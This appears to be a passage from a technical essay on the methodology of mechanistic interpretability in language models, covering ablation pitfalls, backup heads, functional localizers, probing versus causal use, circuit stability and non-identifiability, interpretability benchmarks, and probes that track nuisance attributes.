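The lesions showed that Donkey Kong needed certain transistors that the other two games didn't. But finding that only one of the tested games needs a transistor doesn't establish that the transistor's function concerns that game. A fourth game that used the adder containing that transistor would have shown that the label was wrong. Specificity is always relative to the tasks tested, and a short list of tasks makes many components look specific.

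Jonas and Kording's result shows that an ablation can appear to find a component devoted to one ability where none exists, but it gives no reason to think that language models lack such components. The rules of Donkey Kong are in a program outside the chip, so no transistor could have been devoted to them. A language model that does sums without a calculator must have the ability somewhere in its weights, and training might have concentrated it in a few heads.

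Inference from activity has a different weakness. Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*, examined what he called *reverse inference*, in which researchers see activity in a brain region and conclude that the person is engaged in the mental process they associate with that region. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{process} \mid \text{activity}) = \frac{P(\text{activity} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{activity})}.$$

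Activity in a brain region is weak evidence for a particular mental process when many other processes also activate that region. Poldrack applied this reasoning to Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. In a large database of imaging experiments, the area was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that didn't. Someone who starts at even odds that a task involves language should therefore be about 69% confident after seeing activity there.

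The same arithmetic applies to heads and features. If a head is active on 90% of sums and on 60% of other text, its activity raises the probability that the text is a sum from 50% to only 60%. A researcher who looks only at sums may never measure how often the head is active on other text.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes the parts of a mechanism from its background conditions by *mutual manipulability*, which means that changing the part changes the mechanism's behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. *The Neuroscience Lens* illustrates the difference with a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line is not a stage in making any particular product.

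Ablation tests only whether changing a part changes the behaviour. To test whether changing the behaviour changes the part, *The Neuroscience Lens* proposes fine-tuning a model until it loses an ability and then checking whether the labelled heads have changed. Most of Craver's own examples are simpler, with an experimenter giving an animal a task and recording from the part. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) object that nobody can change a behaviour without also changing some of the parts that produce it, so this second test never involves a clean intervention. A more practical limitation for capability labels is that heads that merely carry numerals to the end of a sentence would pass both tests, since removing them makes the model get sums wrong and giving the model a sum engages them.

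Recovery also works differently in brains and models. Patients with brain injuries often regain abilities over months as other regions take over, although *The Neuroscience Lens* describes an injured brain as unable to adapt to the damage. An ablated model has no chance to relearn, but it can compensate within a single run because later layers compute their outputs from whatever they receive.

### Where the inference breaks in a language model

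When a component is removed, others can compensate. In the indirect-object circuit, *name-mover heads* copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all of these heads, performance (measured by the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names) fell by only about 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. It fell so little because other heads that had contributed little, which they called *backup name movers*, started copying the name instead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw layers compensate in the same way and named this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have explained the redundancy.

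Removing a single head can therefore have almost no effect even if the head does the work in normal operation. The remedy is to remove heads together. If $\Delta(a)$ is the loss from removing head $a$, then

$$\Delta(a,b) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b)$$

measures how far the two stand in for each other. If removing either head costs 2 points and removing both costs 40, the remaining 36 points were hidden by backup. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies this idea to groups of five heads by testing all 31 possible subsets.

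That takes too much compute for larger sets. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) starts with the 30 heads whose individual removal does the most damage, then builds up a set by measuring how much damage removing each further head adds once the heads already chosen are off. This finds partial backups, but removing a head with a perfect backup does no damage on its own, so that head would never be among the first 30.

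The damage from ablating a component can depend on the value that replaces its output. Consider a head whose output along some direction averages 5 and varies between 4 and 6 depending on the input. Only the variation carries information about the input. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which removes only the variation. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5 that later layers have always received, so some of the damage it causes may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of information.

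The average can still carry information about the task. If a researcher averages over addition problems, a head that signals "this is addition" has the same output before and after the ablation, so the experiment misses its contribution. A third option, *resample ablation*, inserts the head's output from a different prompt. The inserted values are realistic, but they carry information about the wrong prompt, so the model may fail because of that false information rather than because the original output is missing.

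The choice of replacement can determine whether a circuit looks complete. With everything outside the 26 indirect-object heads set to its average, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. According to the *Case Study*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that this figure dropped below 50% under other methods. Joshi and colleagues write that circuit discovery measures an effect "for the chosen ablation". A broader claim should be backed by evidence that the result holds under at least one other reasonable replacement.

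Sometimes an ablation does not remove what its author intended. In an attention layer, a final matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads before they enter the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way to code "zero out this head" sets values to zero after this mixing. This removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the target head's contribution in place.

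Almost any sufficiently large lesion will lower the score on a difficult benchmark through general damage, so researchers need random control sets of the same size and type. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the five most important heads, selected on one half of the data, had a larger effect on the other half than nearly all of 1,000 random draws. This held for draws from the whole model and for draws matched by layer.

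A control set may be too weak a comparison if its components do little to begin with. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, found that on average more than 12% of heads are inactive, so a random set will contain heads that do almost nothing. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotional steering in a model that handles images and text, uses more closely matched controls. It pairs each labelled neuron with a control neuron from the same layer whose average activation is within 10% of its own.

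These controls show that a component matters more than comparable components, but not that it matters more for one task than for others. To show that, the researcher has to measure other tasks, matched for difficulty. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues found that removing heads selected for one fact-extraction task broadly damaged the others too. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* scores selectivity as the damage to the labelled family of tasks minus the *largest* damage to any other family. This is stricter than subtracting the average, which can be low even when one other family is badly damaged. It also helps to measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of accuracy, because multiple-choice accuracy can't show which of two lesions is worse once both have reduced it to chance.

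Copying tasks can expose heads that only carry numerals, but transplanting activations between different operations is a more direct way to tell whether a component carries numbers or calculates with them. Suppose a researcher saves a component's activations while the model computes 25 + 13 and inserts them while it computes 40 − 12. If nothing relevant passes through the component, the answer stays at 28. If the component carries the two numbers, later layers will subtract them and the answer should move towards 12. If it has already added them, the answer should move towards 38. The test assumes that later layers use the component's output the same way in both operations, and a muddled answer would suggest that they don't.

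### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

Some studies look for specialised units in language models with a *functional localizer*, a method from neuroscience. To find a person's language areas, researchers scan the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of nonsense words, and select the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to 18 language models. They selected the units that best distinguished sentences from non-words and set them to zero. The models became much worse at language tasks, whereas removing the same number of random units, as a control, had little effect. Similar localizers for reasoning and for theory of mind found specialised units in some models but not in others.

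This is a clear single dissociation between units, since removing the selected units impairs the model while removing random ones does not. It is weaker evidence that capabilities are dissociated, because a language model with impaired language would do badly at nearly everything. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also offers a rival explanation. Language models have a few outlier neurons with very large activations, and setting these to zero can severely impair a model regardless of what they represent. A localizer that looks for large differences in activity may select these neurons, while a random sample would usually miss them. Controls matched for activation size, like those in *FearCaut-Qwen*, would test this explanation.

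In a stricter follow-up test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compared the units that localizers selected with random units and with the least active ones. Removing the least active units sometimes impaired performance more than removing the selected ones. Removing units selected by the mathematics localizer also often impaired theory of mind more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer, which is the reverse of the pattern expected in a double dissociation. These results are strong evidence against these two localizers but are less informative about the language localizer, whose original effects were larger and more consistent across models.

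The choice of localizer material also affects the measured effect. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested whether 13 models use the same units for theory of mind as for understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The estimated effect for its first prediction was 0.59 with one localizer and 0.19 and 0.14 with two others. All three estimates were above zero, but the credible interval for the largest did not overlap with those of the other two. An effect size measured with only one localizer would therefore have depended partly on the choice of stimuli.

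### Readable and used

Ablation and patching can also test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *MicroLens* (2026) gives a clear example from Gemma-3-4B-it. To answer a question about the state that contains Dallas, the model first has to work out that the state is Texas. "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there for another state redirects the answer in 92–98% of cases. Later on, "Texas" is equally readable at the last word of the prompt, but swapping it there, after the layer at which the information has been passed on, almost never changes the answer. Probing alone would not reveal this difference between the two positions.

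The gap between where information is readable and where it affects the output can span much of a network. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a model infers how expert its conversation partner is. The partner's expertise is most readable at layer 8, where changing its representation has no effect on the output. Changing it begins to affect the output near layer 36, where a probe detects little. This delay does not occur when the prompt states the expertise outright. The pattern is unsurprising because what an early layer writes to the residual stream stays available to later layers, whether or not they use it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports a similar order during training, with representations becoming readable before they become causal.

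Grootswagers and colleagues (2018), cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), could decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those regions predicted how people categorised the object. Similarly, Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) lists Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) and Tiwari and colleagues among those who have shown that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what a language model uses.

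Showing that a model uses a property takes more than an intervention that changes the model's behavior. Deleting many directions does some harm whatever they encode. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that when Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing, they therefore compared removing a property's directions with removing the same number of random ones.

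Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows that random directions can be too weak a control. When a multiple-choice question includes a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong answer, three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet their explanations hardly ever mention the expert. To test whether this hint still influences the explanation internally, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction to the hint in one model. The direction predicted the hint almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.95$), and intervening along it changed the explanation's wording probabilities more than intervening along a random direction of matching geometry did. Many researchers would have accepted this as sufficient evidence of internal influence.

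Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction the same way, but with scrambled labels, so that it could not represent which answer the expert had endorsed. This direction produced 61 to 76% of the first direction's effect, so most of the apparent influence of the hint came from the fitting procedure and the kind of activations it was fitted to. A fourth model passed this test on one measure, but the result is hard to interpret because the two directions changed its activations by different amounts.

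If removing a property doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may not use that property, or the removal may have failed. A null result therefore needs a check that the property was actually removed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, a probe could still read the supposedly deleted information at layer 24 with a score of 0.91 to 1.00. The study rightly treats the model's unchanged behaviour as uninterpretable rather than as evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

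### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that if ablation and patching locate where a model stores something, they should also indicate where to change it. This assumption had motivated a popular way of editing facts. The localization method, *causal tracing*, adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" until the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that best bring back the answer are presumed to store the fact.

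Hase and colleagues traced many facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, then edited each fact at different layers and compared the edits with the tracing results. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found nothing. The choice of layer predicted most of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact explained at most about 3% more. The conclusion barely changed across several variants of the editing problem.

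This result is consistent with causal tracing, which restores activations to find which layers carry a fact during one run. Editing weights tests which layers can be made to override the fact, and an early layer can override a fact that a later one normally supplies. But the result does mean that people can no longer rely on successful edits to confirm a localization. For example, a researcher who can make a model add wrongly by changing certain heads has not shown that those heads normally do the adding.

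Later work has tried to explain when a located structure can be used to control a model's output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, treat the causal influence of a direction as the product of three factors: how sensitive the output is to movement along it, how readily the context allows the concept to be promoted, and how well the direction matches the model's representation of the concept in that context. Because the factors multiply, one low value is enough to make the influence weak. Across 50 concepts in four model families, low sensitivity reduced the effect by 84% and an unreceptive context reduced it by 95%. A poor match could even suppress the concept the researcher wanted to promote.

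They also used the analysis to train probes within a restricted part of the activation space. Steering with these probes worked 17% to 118% better than steering with ordinary ones, with a 3% loss in detection. So a probe can be good at both detection and steering if researchers select for both. Ordinary probe training selects only for detection, which is one reason a direction labelled on the basis of its accuracy often steers behaviour less well than expected.

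## Whether different methods find the same component

One prediction for arithmetic heads was that a search that doesn't use ablation should find largely the same heads. Such agreement is convergent evidence, and it is stronger when the two methods make mistakes for different reasons. If each method wrongly selects 5% of the heads that have nothing to do with arithmetic, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will select the same irrelevant head only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If their mistakes have the same cause, the figure can be as high as 5%, in which case the second method rules out none of the first method's mistakes.

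### Which methods are independent

Zero ablation can damage performance just by removing a constant that later layers have always received. Three methods that all set heads to zero may therefore identify the same head even though it carries no information about sums.

Besides ablation and activation patching, *causal* methods include attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what a patch would do, and mask learning, which searches for a small set of connections that preserves the behaviour when the rest are turned off. *Weight-based* methods run no prompts and instead analyse the fixed matrices that determine where an attention head attends and what it writes. *Probes* form a third group.

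| Pair of methods | What they share | What agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation and mean ablation | Prompts, output measure, the idea of removal | The result doesn't depend on one replacement value. |
| Activation patching and attribution patching | Altered inputs, prompts, output measure | The gradient estimate was accurate. |
| Ablating single heads and mask learning | Prompts, output measure, usually the replacement value | The heads matter together as well as singly. |
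| Ablation and a probe | Usually the prompts | The component carries the information and also affects the output. |
| Patching and reading weights | Little except the model | The head's fixed matrices suit the role that the experiment suggests. |

Two variants of patching therefore don't count as independent evidence. But they have so much in common that they should agree, so if they disagree, at least one of them is unreliable.

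When ablation and a probe disagree, the result is harder to interpret, because a model can carry information it doesn't use. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require both kinds of evidence for an explanation of a network's steps. One check translates the activations into the terms of the explanation and tests whether each intermediate value is right. Another replaces a step in the network with the explanation's version and tests whether the output stays the same. They point out that the best-known causal frameworks tend to omit the first check, so an explanation can predict the output while getting the intermediate steps wrong.

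### Reliability

Before comparing two methods, a researcher should check how consistent each method's scores are. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from stable differences between the things measured, with the rest due to error. A researcher can estimate the reliability of importance scores for attention heads by splitting the prompts in half, scoring every head on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores.

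Unreliable measures can't agree closely even when they measure the same thing. Treat each score as a true value plus random error. If the errors of methods $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is

$$r_{XY} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}} \;\le\; \sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}},$$

where $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are their reliabilities and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the true values. Psychologists call this weakening *attenuation*. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the limit is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. An observed correlation of 0.5 looks mediocre, but it would imply a correlation of about 0.79 between the true values.

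Using more prompts raises the limit. Doubling the number of prompts for the weaker method would raise its reliability from 0.5 to about 0.67, and the limit to 0.73. A correlation well above the limit suggests that the methods share errors, perhaps because both used the same unrepresentative prompts.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how stable circuits are. In GPT-2 Small, they computed the exact effect of patching each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Researchers usually keep only the connections whose average effect passes a cut-off, so this variation can change which connections are included in the circuit.

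They then repeated the search on 100 *bootstrap* datasets. Each one consists of prompts drawn at random from the original set with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561, averaged over three models and three simple language tasks. It was 0.790 for fresh prompts from the same generators and 0.799 for paraphrases. Resampling the prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did, probably in part because a bootstrap dataset contains fewer distinct prompts.

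Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under bootstrapping is above 0.8. Many of their own circuits modelled the behaviour poorly. On average, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, so circuits that model the behaviour better might be more stable.

Reliability also includes stability under choices that should make no difference. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that attribution patching returned different circuits for indirect object identification when only the names in the sentences changed. Another method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those that matter little. Its result depended on the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads within a layer. The circuits averaged about 353 connections, and 174 of these appeared in every run.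 Methods that start from random values need a similar check across random seeds, just as researchers compare sparse-autoencoder features from separate training runs.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two methods each select $k$ of a model's $N$ components at random. Each component in the first set has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the second, so the sets share about $k^2/N$ components. Their union then has about $2k - k^2/N$ components, and the Jaccard index is approximately

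$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

If each set contains 10% of the components, the index expected by chance is $0.1/1.9 \approx 0.05$. An index of 0.3 would then be about six times the chance level, even though most of the selected components would appear in only one set. But chance alone gives 0.33 if each set contains half the components, and 0.82 if each contains 90%, which would exceed the suggested threshold of 0.8. An index is therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets.

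Differences in circuit size also limit the index. In one of Méloux and colleagues' comparisons, two variants of attribution patching found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the same task. If the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been 10/28, or about 0.36. The circuits shared only three connections, which gave an index of 0.086, so the difference in size explains only part of the disagreement.

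The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to be selected. If both methods favour late layers for reasons unrelated to the task, their selections will overlap more than the formula predicts. Random sets used for comparison should therefore have the same number of components of each type in each layer as the real sets, as they should in ablation experiments.

### A high overlap that came from breaking ties

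In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four of the tasks need a single rule, such as combining proofs of $p$ and $q$ into a proof of $p \land q$ ("$p$ and $q$"). The other five combine rules, for example to prove $(p \land q) \lor r$ ("$p$ and $q$, or $r$") from the same premises. The names vary and the problems include irrelevant premises, but the rules stay fixed, so the researchers know exactly what each task requires.

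They extracted three kinds of circuit from each model:

- The *core circuit* is a compact set of attention outputs and MLP neurons that still predicts the right proof step when the other candidates are ablated.
- The *extended support graph* uses the same test but also includes the parts that read, route and write information.
- The *fixed-loss pruning graph* ranks components and keeps the smallest number, among those tried, whose loss after ablation stays within a budget.

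All three rely on ablation, so agreement between them would be weak convergent evidence.

Sheng and Fu's main comparison was between an ordinary dense model and a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, each with 1,024 heads. For each extracted circuit, they counted the connections that passed through each head and selected the ten heads with the highest counts. The average Jaccard index between the two models was 0.666 on problems that both solved, or about eight shared heads out of ten. On near misses it was 0.554. This overlap looks like good evidence that the two models use the same heads.

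However, many heads had equal counts, and the code broke ties by taking heads in the order it listed them, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the extracted circuits or the counts, the index fell to 0.028 and 0.027, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

A standard comparison with chance didn't reveal that the agreement came from the tie-breaking rule. Random sets drawn from the heads selected at least once gave an index of about 0.2, so the original 0.666 was highly significant (p < 0.001), but the random sets didn't reproduce that rule. A suitable control has to go through every step used to produce the real sets, including tie-breaking.

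The low overlap between the models isn't surprising in itself, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Head 15 in one model need not have the same function as head 15 in a separately trained one. When Sheng and Fu ranked heads directly by the damage from ablating them, the overlap index was 0.0059, compared with about 0.0053 for random sets of ten heads.

They also compared methods within a single model, which is a better test of convergence. They used connection counts to select ten heads for each of nine tasks, or 90 selections in all. In the dense model, 31 of these were among the 100 heads whose ablation did the most damage on the same task, compared with 46 in the sparse model. Random selection would give about nine. The two methods partly agree, but the agreement is less impressive than a comparison with nine suggests, because the counts come from circuits that the researchers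 found by ablation and the selected heads cluster in certain layers.

Repeating the extraction on the same sparse model gave an index of about 0.8 for groups of connections. Random sets of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77, because there were few groups to choose from. Circuit size was more informative, because the order of three training conditions by circuit size was the same across repeated extractions. However, two circuits can be the same size without sharing any components.

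### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data and careful tie-breaking can reduce instability, but they can't help if several circuits pass the test equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if even unlimited data of the available kind would leave more than one possible answer. Unstable results can be a sign of this, but they can also come from noise.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for non-identifiability without noise, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these had more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Some of the 85 may differ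 only by a connection that does nothing, but they report that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

Larger networks had more valid explanations, but networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks and has to learn far more tasks, so it is unclear whether it would have more valid explanations or fewer.

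Chen and colleagues found multiple circuits in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. They searched for a circuit that performed the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits combined.

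Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. The model has about 32,500 connections, so random sets of these sizes would share about 46 and have an index of 1.9%. The circuits therefore overlap about twice as much as random ones, even though the search penalized overlap. Their main figure for twenty searches without the penalty also understates how much the circuits share. Only 20 connections appeared in all twenty circuits, or 0.3% of the 6,560 that appeared in any, but twenty random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them and would together cover about 15,000. The searches favored one region of the network, though they did not converge on one circuit.

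Such results may mean that the label is *underdetermined*, because the model uses only one of several circuits and the test can't tell which. Or they may mean that the mechanism is *redundant*, because the model has several ways to do the task. Chen and colleagues favour redundancy and argue that the circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation.

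Removing one circuit at a time helps decide between these readings. If two circuits are redundant, the model should still do the task when either one is removed and fail when both are. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 93% of the second, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The second circuit may need the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network may interfere with it. Either way, it couldn't do the task in the damaged model, which counts against redundancy for this pair. The search also favored circuits whose removal broke the task, so the pair isn't a random sample of the possible circuits.

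Other results also suggest that the test is too permissive. When a mask-learning method only required circuits to get the name right, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4%. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues prove that low-overlap circuits must exist in large models if the contributions of connections roughly add up. The number of subsets of connections grows so quickly with the size of the model that many of them produce almost the same total. This argument depends on the number of subsets, so it would apply even if training had given the model only one way of doing the task.

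Redundancy can occur even on a small scale. Chen and colleagues found three connections that together achieved 86.7% accuracy with everything else set to zero. Removing any one of them from the full model reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so ablating them one at a time would have suggested that none mattered. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

The two readings call for different labels. If a mechanism is redundant, the label belongs to the whole set of alternatives, and deleting the ability means removing all of them. If the label is underdetermined, the researcher has shown only that the circuit can do the task on its own, and needs other evidence to find out whether the model uses it. Méloux and colleagues say that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who wants only to predict or control the output. Accepting several is reasonable for a label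 such as "a circuit that can do this task", but not for one that specifies where in the model a capability is located.

### Networks with a known mechanism

All these comparisons test methods against each other, since nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2. The alternative is to build a network whose mechanism is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks each "x" and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks, so a search method that returns any other components is wrong.

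Compiled models differ from trained ones, however, in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own part of the residual stream. A method could therefore do well on them and fail on an ordinary model. To address this, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used gradient descent to train the 86 transformers in *InterpBench* to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped the value of a variable in the intended program, swapped the activations of the matching component in the transformer, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also penalised any change in the output when they swapped the activations of components outside the circuit. The resulting weights look much more like those of naturally trained models than compiled weights do.

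Gupta and colleagues then ranked search methods by how well they recovered the true circuits. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns a mask over whole components. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version that averages gradients over several steps rivalled ACDC. These results apply to models with a single circuit, because the training penalises any component outside it that affects the answer. They don't show what a method would return for a model with redundant mechanisms.

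The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses both kinds of test. On four ordinary language models, Mueller and colleagues measure how closely circuits of many sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score. They also trained one model with a known circuit for indirect object identification, and use AUROC to measure how well each method ranks the true connections above the others. A separate track tests whether methods can find where a model represents a specified variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

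The two tests of circuits can give very different results. Exact patching of each connection had the best score for reproducing GPT-2's behaviour on indirect object identification, at 0.02, where lower is better and random circuits scored 0.75. But its AUROC on the model with the known circuit was only 0.28, worse than chance. Success on the first test therefore can't stand in for success on the second. These results don't show that exact patching is generally bad at finding circuits, since they come from different models and Mueller and colleagues gave the method fewer examples because it is slow.

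*Information flow routes*, a method without interventions, had the opposite pattern. It keeps a connection if what one component writes closely resembles what the next one reads. On the known circuit, its AUROC was 0.71, the same as that of a leading version of attribution patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, its circuits for the same task reproduced the behaviour worse than random circuits did (0.84 against 0.74, where lower is better), while those from attribution patching were almost perfect. The behavioural test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered input, and attribution patching uses the same replacement to score connections. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this favours methods that use the same replacement, so part of attribution patching's advantage comes from how the benchmark measures success.

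## Whether a probe tracks the named concept or something correlated with it

Even when several methods find the same component, they can mislead a researcher if the labelled concept is correlated with something else in the data. In restaurant reviews, for example, customers who praise the service usually also praise the food, so a probe for opinions about service can do well by responding partly to opinions about food. Klein calls an attribute like opinion about food a *nuisance*, meaning that it is distinct from the labelled concept (the *target*) but may be correlated with it in the data. Discriminant evidence shows that a probe's score doesn't depend on the nuisance among texts with the same target value.

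### Why a perfect AUROC is not enough

Let $T$ be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Klein compares two scores, $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + aN$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.6$, the four possible cases are:

| Service ($T$) | Food ($N$) | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Change in $s_2$ if only the food opinion flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
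| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

On $s_2$, every review that praises the service scores at least 1 and every other review scores at most 0.6. Both scores therefore rank all positive cases above all negative ones and have an AUROC of 1. The same holds for any $a$ below 1. Testing on more reviews wouldn't reveal the difference, even if they covered all four cases equally. Rewriting only the sentence about the food would, because it changes $s_2$ and not $s_1$.

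A probe can be accurate even when its score depends more on the nuisance than on the target. Suppose $a = 1.4$, and the two opinions match in 90% of reviews. The score then ranks a pair wrongly only when one review has bad service and good food (1.4) and the other has good service and bad food (1.0). These reviews make up 10% of the negative cases and 10% of the positive ones, so 1% of pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.99.

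A test for discriminant evidence has to compare cases with the same target value. An overall correlation between the score and the nuisance isn't informative, because even a perfect measure of service would have one. In these reviews, $s_1$ predicts the food opinion with an AUROC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear scores. Suppose a score's average differs by $\delta$ between the two target classes and doesn't depend on the nuisance within either class. Its average still differs between the two nuisance groups, by $\delta$ times the difference in how common the target is in each group. Here that is $0.8\,\delta$.

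### Klein's study

Klein tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it in four settings:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | How the edits change the nuisance | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | People rewrote what the review says about the food. | 86 of 210 |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. | 1,451 of 1,561 |
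| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | "doesn't work" becomes "fails" | 834 of 1,427 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" | 736 of 1,083 |

Two language models judged every pair of texts without knowing which text was edited. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the target was the same, the text was still fluent and nothing else important had changed. The judges also had to confirm that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon settings, where Klein checked this with a word list. *Placebo edits*, which replace neutral words with synonyms, show how much a score moves when the text changes but the target and the nuisance do not.

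For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 linear probes that differed in layer, fitting method and strength of regularisation. The training data contained equal numbers of both target classes. The nuisance matched the target in a share $\rho$ of the texts, which Klein set to 0.5 (no correlation), 0.7 or 0.9. The main measures of a probe's score $s$ are:

- **Decodability** is the AUROC of $s$ for the target on test data with the same $\rho$ as the training data.
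- **Leakage** is how well $s$ predicts the nuisance within each target class: $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\left|\mathrm{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T=t) - 0.5\right|$.
- **Conflict accuracy** is the AUROC of $s$ for the target on only the cases where $T \neq N$.
- **Nuisance sensitivity** is how far nuisance edits move the score, as a fraction of the gap between the target classes:

$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{1}{\Delta_T}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,\bigl[s(x_i') - s(x_i)\bigr].$$

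Here $x_i'$ is the edited version of text $x_i$, and $\Delta_T$ is the difference between the average scores of the two target classes when target and nuisance are uncorrelated. The sign $d_i$ is +1 if the edit moves the nuisance to the value that usually accompanies $T = 1$ in training, and −1 otherwise. Opposite movements can cancel in this average, so Klein also reports the average absolute movement, $|\mathrm{CF}_N|$. For the restaurant reviews, $\mathrm{CF}_T$ similarly measures the response to edits of the service opinion.

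The measures give different pictures of the simple scores from the earlier example, with $\rho = 0.9$:

| Measure | $T$ | $T + 0.6N$ | $T + 1.4N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conflict accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuisance sensitivity | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

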